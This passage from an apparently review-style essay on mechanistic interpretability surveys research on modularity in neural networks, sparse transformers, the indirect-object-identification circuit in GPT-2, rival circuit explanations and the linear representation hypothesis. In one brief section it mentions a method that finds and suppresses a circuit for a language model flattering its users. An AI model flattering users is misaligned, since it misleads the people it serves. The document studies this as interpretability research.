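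Each network had two groups of 100 neurons, and each group received its own handwritten digit. If the digits were both odd or both even, the network had to report one of them, and otherwise the other. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and pass on a single bit, whether that digit was odd or even. The neurons within a group were fully connected, and Béna and Goodman varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the groups. They expressed structural modularity as *Q*, which compares the share of connections that fall within groups with the share expected from random wiring. For these networks,

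*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)),

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for complete separation.

They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained only the last step of each group's output, behind a bottleneck of five neurons, to see which digit could be identified from it. They searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised a given digit and counted how many lay in each group. They also checked how similar a group's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. The retraining and activity measures hardly rose until *Q* exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups remained. The weight count rose earlier, but not substantially until *Q* was around 0.4. A network could therefore seem fairly modular, with a *Q* of 0.35, and have almost no specialisation.

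Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that groups of 25 neurons specialised only weakly even when the network's modularity score, *Q*, was above 0.4. Specialisation increased when the groups were small, had few connections between them and received separate inputs, and it decreased when the two input digits tended to match. When both groups received both digits, they specialised mainly if neither was large enough to recognise both.

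A *p* of 0.01 means that about 1% of a group's connections lead out of it. In the pruned image classifiers, between 43% and 52% of the connection strength left the average cluster. The comparison is rough because the number of clusters differs, and because the first figure is a share of connections while the second is a share of their total strength. Béna and Goodman also suggest that their threshold may be so extreme because the groups needed to exchange only one bit. Even so, their results show that a moderately low n-cut is not enough to infer that groups do separate jobs.

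Other researchers looked for modules by function rather than by wiring. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber froze a trained network's weights and learned a *mask*, which switches each weight on or off, to keep only the weights needed for one function. They reasoned that a modular network should use different weights for different functions and the same weights wherever a function recurs. They found some specialisation, but common architectures did not reuse weights when a function recurred. For example, a network trained to add two separate pairs of numbers largely used different weights for each addition.

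A researcher studying the network one part at a time could work out how it adds the first pair and still not know how it adds the second. But masks have to be used carefully, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. Béna and Goodman, who used a similar method, point out that masking can yield well-performing subnetworks even from random weights, and they checked that their masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

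*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (2022), by Richard Lange, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording (a co-author of the microprocessor study), grouped neurons by what they do. One family of methods grouped neurons that responded similarly to changes in the input, and another grouped neurons that had similar effects on the output when changed. Dropout greatly increased modularity, as it had in the wiring studies. Methods within a family produced mostly similar groups, but the groups differed widely between families. A neuron could thus belong with one set of neurons based on what drives it and with another based on what it affects, so finding one good division of a network does not show that it is the only one.

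### Communities in language models

These studies mostly used small networks, many of them image classifiers. Researchers have since begun to look for modules in language models, where attention heads are not directly connected the way neurons in adjacent layers are. Heads pass information through the shared running vector, so each can in principle affect any later head.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the directions that one component writes to match the directions that another reads from. If *W* is the matrix by which the first component writes and *R* the matrix by which the second reads, their coupling is

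*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the directions were random, *C*² would average 1/*d*, where *d* is the length of the shared vector. In seven models of the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, between 70% and 89% of head pairs differed from this value by more than two standard deviations. Some coupled more strongly than chance and others more weakly. Before training, only 2–3% of pairs differed that much in either direction.

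Wang then kept the strongest couplings among the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model and divided the resulting graph into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's *induction heads*, which help it continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed. Wang froze the contributions of all 30 heads at their averages and tested the model on random sequences that each appeared twice. The model lost 94.7% of its ability to predict the second copy from the first. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9% of that ability, and freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

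This is good evidence that wiring can indicate function in a language model, but some of the contrast comes from Wang's choice of control. The community contains the five induction heads already known to do most of the copying, while the random sets may contain none of them. A stricter control would freeze those five heads together with 25 random ones. Wang tested this community because its function was known in advance, so the result does not establish that the other four communities have distinct functions. This community is also not used only for copying repeated text, since it contains two of the three heads that supply the right name in another well-studied task. In larger models, such a community can include more than half the heads in a layer, which is large for a single part.

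Strong couplings can also mislead. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, discusses *interference weights*. Because of superposition, two components that never interact on real text can have a large weight between them. Someone who reads only the wiring would see a connection that plays no useful role.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for modules by function instead. They pruned Llama models to find which blocks of weights mattered for each dataset, labelled the datasets with the skills they require, and grouped blocks that served similar skills. The resulting communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but these did not match familiar categories such as memory or language. Training only the community associated with a skill had no clear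 advantage over training a random selection of blocks of the same size, and training the whole model worked best. This is weaker evidence against modules than it may seem, because a model can learn something new in one place even if it stores related skills in another.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules whose members are active on the same texts. Their algorithm beat standard clustering methods, and they report that the modules have meaningful topics. But to simplify the problem, they required every neuron to belong to exactly one module and chose the number of modules themselves. The algorithm would therefore divide any table of activations into separate modules, even a table from an untrained network. The division may be a useful heuristic for finding neurons worth studying,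 but it would be evidence of modularity only if it were better than the divisions the same algorithm finds in suitably scrambled data. The 320 shuffles in the earlier work served this purpose.

### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary training yields only weak modules, researchers can change the training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty for networks that are hard to divide. They calculated the matrix *I* − *D*⁻¹*A*, where *A* is the table of connection strengths, *D* is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees and *I* is the identity matrix. This matrix has one eigenvalue of zero for each disconnected piece of the graph, so several eigenvalues close to zero indicate pieces that are almost disconnected. Penalising the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues pushes a network towards a division into four clusters. In small networks trained on shrunken images of digits,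 this made the wiring more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled networks, with little loss of accuracy. But calculating eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large networks, and Béna and Goodman showed that clusters in the wiring may still perform overlapping functions.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of their networks' weights to be zero, without specifying which clusters should form. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others or take part in many unrelated computations.

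The models were trained to continue Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a set standard. A learned mask selected which neurons and channels to keep, and the rest were frozen at their average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, when both performed equally well on code in general. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model performed much worse on the task.

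The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose sign depends on whether the mark is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The circuit is far from isolated by Simon's standard, but a person can list and inspect every connection.

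Gao and colleagues still spent about a day understanding each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, several nodes often shared a concept while also doing other things. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

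*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on natural language. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had reported, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning created the behaviour by deleting selected nodes, leaving a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match the name, needed about ten nodes.

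Pruning could also replace one rule with another. In a different task, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only examples in which the names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second. With two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time. Many of the pruned circuits almost never did, so they had relied on a shortcut the full model did not use.

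Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also replaced deleted activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. In hindsight, Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand and tested their descriptions with separate patching experiments, so their findings about these circuits are better supported than their general comparison of sizes. It is an open question whether sparse models still have much smaller circuits when the pruning method must preserve the original computation.

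Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying individual weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places with a short computer program. The description had to account for most of the weight's effect on new text and could not apply to more than half of all positions. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The models with 9.6% and 1.5% had the same architecture and training text, so sparsity is the likely cause of the difference between them. Most weights in the sparse models still failed, perhaps because their effects are hard to describe or because they make sense only in combination.

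### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

Weight-sparse models show that gradient descent can find readable solutions to some simple tasks when the sparsity constraint rules out tangled ones. This refutes the view that neural networks are unreadable by nature, but it doesn't show whether a network with ordinary weights solves the same tasks in the same way.

The large amount of compute that sparsity requires does not settle whether ordinary networks already work through small, separate circuits either. If they do, forcing them to work that way should arguably take little extra compute. But an ordinary network may use superposition to pack a much larger sparse network into a small space, and unpacking it would require a much wider network and hence more computation. Some of the extra compute also comes from present hardware, which handles scattered nonzero weights badly, rather than from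 the form of the solution.

Predictions that transfer from sparse to ordinary networks are better evidence, and Gao and colleagues made one. Their sparse model decided whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal so much that the model would close only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which nobody had trained to be readable. The prediction could easily have failed. However, the dense models may use a different method that also weakens with length, so the result is stronger evidence for a shared weakness than for a shared circuit.

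Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, simple functions that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same properties in a form that researchers can find and alter. They are weaker evidence that it computes them by the same steps as the sparse model, because training rewarded the sparse model and the bridges for matching the dense model.

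Ordinary networks may also be less tangled than the figures for single weights suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. So a network in which few weights make sense alone can still have larger units that do. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Training simpler models cannot rule that out, so researchers also have to look for circuits in ordinary ones.

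## Small circuits for single tasks

The best-known circuit in an ordinary language model comes from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task *indirect object identification* (IOI). Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

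A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

They worked backwards from the output. First they looked for heads that directly affect the choice between the names, then for heads that influence those, and so on. At each step they used *path patching*, which replaces one head's influence on a chosen later component with the influence it has in a sentence with three unrelated names. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

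| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal its position |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal by a longer route, using the record left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John" |
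| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push down the name they attend to, which makes the model less confident |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name mover heads are missing |

The evidence for the name mover heads is good. When the researchers simulated one of them attending fully to a name, in over 95% of cases that name was among the five words the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They had less evidence for the duplicate token and induction heads, and skipped some checks for lack of time. Induction heads usually copy a word, but here they pass on a position, so a head's function can depend on the task.

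Whether the circuit is small depends on how one counts. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but they matter only at certain words, and these combinations of head and position are 1.1% of the total. Wang and colleagues also left every neuron block running, and when they knocked out all the blocks after the first, the model could not do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

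To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages over sentences that had the same structure but three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average difference for the whole model was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

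*Faithfulness* requires the circuit C to perform about as well as the model M. The performance gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the story. If a model had two separate circuits for the task and needed only one, either would pass. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the model to suffer equally when they lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

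|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole group. But when they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score. The model could evidently do much of the task in ways that their circuit did not include.

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make its contribution visible. With that set removed, removing the head itself changed performance by at least 1% of the model's score. This rules out useless heads, though 1% is a low threshold.

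On faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads would have looked better than the full circuit, because its score came within 0.1 of the model's. But it did worse on completeness tests that used random sets and whole groups of heads, although the targeted search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find sentences that cause the model to make mistakes. The circuit detects repetition, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted an extra sentence about Mary, so that both names appeared twice, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but knowing it helped them decide where to look.

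### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, expecting to find any they had missed. To their surprise, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, had started to do the copying. Of the eight most important backup heads, four had already resembled name mover heads before the knockout, while the others had attended to the names in different ways.

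Such *self-repair* is common. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a model recalls facts, knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models across sizes and families also compensate, though usually incompletely, when single heads are knocked out on ordinary text.

Because other heads can compensate for an ablated head, ablation is weaker evidence of what that head does. Suppose a head adds 2 units to the right answer's score, and other heads add 1.9 more when it is removed. The score falls by only 0.1, and a researcher might conclude that the head does almost nothing. Measuring the head's direct contribution in the intact model avoids that mistake, but it doesn't explain what the replacement heads are for. They copy names in the damaged model but may do little of this in the intact one,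 so an ablation partly shows how the rest of the model responds to damage.

Self-repair also counts against a strong form of the modularity assumption. If one head's behavior depends on whether another is working, researchers cannot study the two entirely separately. But the heads still have describable roles, like the components of Bechtel's integrated systems.

### Turning the circuit claim into statistical tests

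*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested how well six published circuits meet explicit standards. Two were synthetic, made by compiling short programs into transformers, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were discovered circuits for IOI, continuing repeated text (induction), completing the documentation of Python code (docstring), and choosing a later year after "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" (greater-than).

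They treated a circuit as a set of connections, or *edges*, and wrote a null hypothesis for each test. In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject that hypothesis. In the last two, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is unremarkable, so the data should reject it if the circuit is good.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Discovered circuits that passed |
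|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random example, the circuit outscores the model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | None |
| Independence | The model's score is statistically independent of the score it gets without the circuit | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing a randomly added one over 90% of the time | Induction, docstring |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | All four, but against random circuits of different sizes |
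| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size at most 90% of the time | All four against random circuits outside the circuit; all but docstring against random circuits from the whole model |

Both synthetic circuits passed the three ideal tests, so the standards are attainable, but the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful. In the sufficiency test, however, these two circuits beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model, while the induction and docstring circuits beat random ones that contained 30%.

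Some of the failures are less serious than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower would fail even if it chose the right name every time. Passing can also be weak evidence, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss one.

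The results also depended on the method of removal. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, replacing the whole IOI circuit did more damage than replacing everything in the model. Perhaps mixing activations from the original and altered sentences disrupts the model more than using only those from the altered one. The difference did not appear when they set activations to zero instead.

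Outperforming random circuits is good evidence that a circuit is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is the right one, because random edges rarely form a circuit that works. A stronger test would compare it with a different circuit found by an equally careful search.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such rival explanations. They asked whether explanations in interpretability are *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence and the field's criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained to compute Boolean functions, which turn zeros and ones into a single zero or one.

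Their main example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. One algorithm checks that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0. The two always give the same answer but use different intermediate results, so one might expect to be able to tell which one a network uses by looking inside it.

A simple network, smaller than theirs, shows why it may not. Let

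p = ReLU(A + B), q = ReLU(A + B − 1), r = ReLU(1 − A − B),

output = (1 + p − 3q − r) / 2.

| A | B | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron q is on only if both inputs, A and B, are 1, and r only if neither is. To interpret p, we must decide which of its values count as on. If 1 and 2 both count, p means "A or B", and the output is 1 when p is on and q is off. If only 2 counts, p means "A and B", and the output is 1 when all three neurons are off. Both readings fit every activation and every output, but they describe different algorithms.

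Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons and tried two strategies, the first of which was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they listed the logic gates that matched its activations, given the gates they had assigned to the neurons before it. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each and 45,543 in total.

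The second strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers chose two XOR algorithms and searched for neurons that could stand for each intermediate result. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm to the value it takes on another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, in which every such change had the same effect on the algorithm and the network.

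The problem grew with the size of the network. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These figures exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

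In these counts, two circuits are different even if they share most of their connections, and the same algorithm located in different neurons counts as two explanations. Someone who wants to know only which algorithm the network uses would count far fewer. But the counts are too low in one respect, because the first strategy considered only interpretations that assigned each gate to a single neuron.

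XOR is also a simple task, so many explanations can fit a network trained on it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with more gates, up to four. Language models learn far more tasks, which should reduce the number, but they are also much larger, which should increase it. Experiments on small networks cannot show which effect is larger.

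### Different searches, different circuits

Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two Llama models. Small changes to the data or the settings often produced very different circuits. The methods caused some of this variation, but even the exact effect of a single edit varied widely between IOI sentences.

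In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different IOI circuits in GPT-2. After finding one, they penalised the next search for reusing its edges. They obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined and close to what chance would produce. Across 20 such searches, 11 edges appeared every time.

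Chen and colleagues' results do not quite establish their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in the normal model. The second circuit could do the task alone, but removing the first reduced the model's accuracy to 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The few edges the circuits shared may have been essential, or the search may have assembled a mechanism that the full model does not use.

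A tiny circuit they found makes the second possibility more plausible. It has three edges, leading from the input through the first neuron block and one attention head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. If the numbering is the same in both papers, the head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name mover heads, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. In the tiny circuit, the head receives no information about which words to attend to, so it presumably attends to all of them equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. This solves the task, but the head contributes differently in the full model.

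In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated words from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges. But circuits found with common words mostly worked on rare ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also checked that their method could detect real differences by training small models to follow two rules with separate components. Their results suggest that, at least for copying, there is one stable mechanism without sharp boundaries.

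Some of the variation may come from how the task is defined. IOI sentences can mention the two names in either order. Chen and colleagues found circuits that avoided all three edges of the tiny circuit only when they treated the two orders as separate tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on an equal mixture of two tasks were faithful to both, but circuits found on either task alone were not. A search will return a circuit for any set of prompts, even if the model processes them differently. Jonas and Kording made a similar mistake when they treated each game as a separate behaviour of a chip.

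### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues take a pragmatic view of their own results, suggesting that an explanation that predicts or controls a model may be good enough even if others would work as well. *CircuitSteer* (2026), for example, finds a circuit for an unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user, and combines the circuit's features into directions used to suppress the behaviour. Two different samples of examples produced flattery circuits that shared only 58% of their edges, but the resulting directions were almost the same (cosine similarity 0.97) and reduced flattery by almost the same amount. The method averages over many features, so the exact choice of edges matters little.

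This reply works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions in the cases that matter. Many of Drori's pruned circuits for pronouns, for example, behaved differently from the full model on new pairs of names. Anyone who relies on an explanation in new situations needs to know which rivals remain and where their predictions differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore recommend that researchers state the whole class of explanations that cannot be distinguished using their evidence. In their view, an ablation supports a claim about its effect on the tested prompts, but "not yet a unique localisation".

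Stricter criteria could also reduce the number of rival explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single one out in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those it leaves out. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that stricter requirements help. Their circuits had 35 of 644 edges in common when the searches only had to preserve the choice between the two names, and 226 of 787 when the searches had to preserve the model's probabilities for every possible next word. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by proving that a circuit matches the model over continuous ranges of inputs and patched values, not just on a sample. Such proofs rule out circuits that work only by luck on the test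 sentences, though more than one circuit may still meet the standard.

### One failed circuit and the general claim

The tests by Shi and colleagues refute the claim that the published IOI circuit is an exact and minimal account of how GPT-2 small does the task, but not the claim that the model has some small circuit for IOI, let alone that language models generally work through small circuits. Removing the unnecessary 20% of the published circuit already gives another candidate. However many candidates fail, a small circuit could still exist unless someone has searched all the possibilities, which so far is feasible only for tiny networks.

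Researchers have mostly used the general claim as a heuristic. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit was incomplete but kept it as a partial account. This was reasonable because their search had led them to the backup heads and to sentences that cause the model to make mistakes, both of which they could check directly. But these successes are stronger evidence for the particular findings than for the general claim.

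The ease of finding circuits is a bigger problem for the general claim than the failure of any one circuit. If a search can produce a circuit for almost anything, finding one is no evidence that the model works that way. Drori's pruning produced one even for a nonsense rule, though with about three times as many nodes as for a sensible task. A similar comparison could make the general claim testable. Researchers could specify in advance how small a circuit must be and how closely it must match the model under ablation, then run the same search on rules the model never learned. If the circuits for those rules were just as small and faithful as the ones for real tasks, finding a circuit for a real task would reflect the search method rather than how the model works.

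## Concepts as directions: the linear representation hypothesis

The attention heads in GPT-2's circuits, like single neurons, can do more than one job, so many researchers instead look for a network's parts among the directions in its activation space. This search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which few of these researchers test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis. Eleven offered examples in its favour, six offered counterexamples, and nearly forty assumed it to justify a method.

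### Writing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Let *z*_i(*x*) be the value of feature *i* on input *x*, for example 1 if a text is about cats and 0 if it isn't. *Linear representation* means, as before, that the activation vector is a weighted sum,

*h*(*x*) = Σ *z*_i(*x*) *a*_i,

where *a*_i is the representation vector of feature *i*. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a probe vector *b*_i such that

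|⟨*b*_i, *h*(*x*)⟩ − *z*_i(*x*)| < ε,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and ε is a small error. The first claim is about how the network writes a feature, and the second is about how a later layer or a researcher can read it. Since a neuron starts by taking a dot product, it can pick up a linearly accessible feature in one step.

A feature's probe and its representation vector can point in different directions. Suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" then read the two features perfectly. A happy text about cats has the activation (2, 1), and both probes return 1. But a researcher who added the "cat" probe to the activation to strengthen the "cat" feature would also lower the "happy" reading by 1.

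Garg and colleagues also calculated how many features such a code can hold. Suppose there are *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough, by a classical result on recovering sparse signals. For linear decoding, they proved that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough and that at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling *k* roughly doubles the dimensions needed when any decoding procedure is allowed, and roughly quadruples them when decoding must be linear.

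The square comes from interference. A probe for feature *i* also picks up ⟨*b*_i, *a*_j⟩ from every other active feature *j*. To keep the total of up to *k* such terms below ε, it is enough to keep each below ε/*k*. Random vectors with entries of ±1/√*d*, used as both representation vectors and probes, are likely to meet this limit once *d* reaches about 4*k*² ln(*m*)/ε². For a million features, ten active at once and an error below 0.5, that is about 22,000 dimensions. This guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign, so a network that tolerates occasional errors could need fewer dimensions. The result shows that linear codes can represent a huge number of features, but it does not show that networks use such codes.

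### All features or some

The distinction between the strong and weak versions of the hypothesis comes from a 2024 essay, *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. His strong version covers "all or nearly all" features. He considered the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features does not show that there is nothing else to find.

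What he called the strong *feature* hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. It combines the strong linear version with the readability assumption. Researchers who take it for granted can always attribute an unexplained behaviour to a feature they have yet to find, but there may be no such feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The program contained no explicit rule for this, and the tendency came from how the rest of it worked.

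### A board game and a change of description

Finding a property in a network's activations does not show that the network represents it. In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for representation. The activations must carry *information* about the property, the network must *use* that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property. A network that classifies animals would fail the second condition if its activations carried information about the weather in each photograph but the network didn't use it.

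*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that task-specific conditions make claims about representation less general, and rejects the third condition because misrepresentation alone explains nothing. The third condition still suggests a useful experiment, in which researchers deliberately make the activations wrong and check whether the network behaves accordingly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT model to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes to recover from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this better than linear ones, and using them to edit the activations changed the model's moves. So the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

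Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the same squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for black and white had been right only 62–75% of the time. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer.

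The difference can arise because colour depends on the product of two variables. For an occupied square, let *r* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise. Let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *r* × *t* = +1. No weighted sum of *r* and *t*, with any threshold, gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour can fail even if the network stores both *r* and *t* linearly. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying them.

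One could say that researchers rescued the hypothesis by redefining the feature after the first test failed. With enough freedom in defining the feature, this always works, because every direction *w* linearly encodes some function of the input, namely ⟨*w*, *h*(*x*)⟩. The hypothesis has empirical content only if someone can specify the feature without looking at the activations.

"Mine" and "yours" meet that requirement. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that which moves are legal depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's, so one could have derived this description from the rules. The description also gave Nanda and colleagues a new way to control the model's behaviour, by simple vector arithmetic on its representation of the board. This is evidence that the model uses that representation and can be made to misrepresent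 the game.

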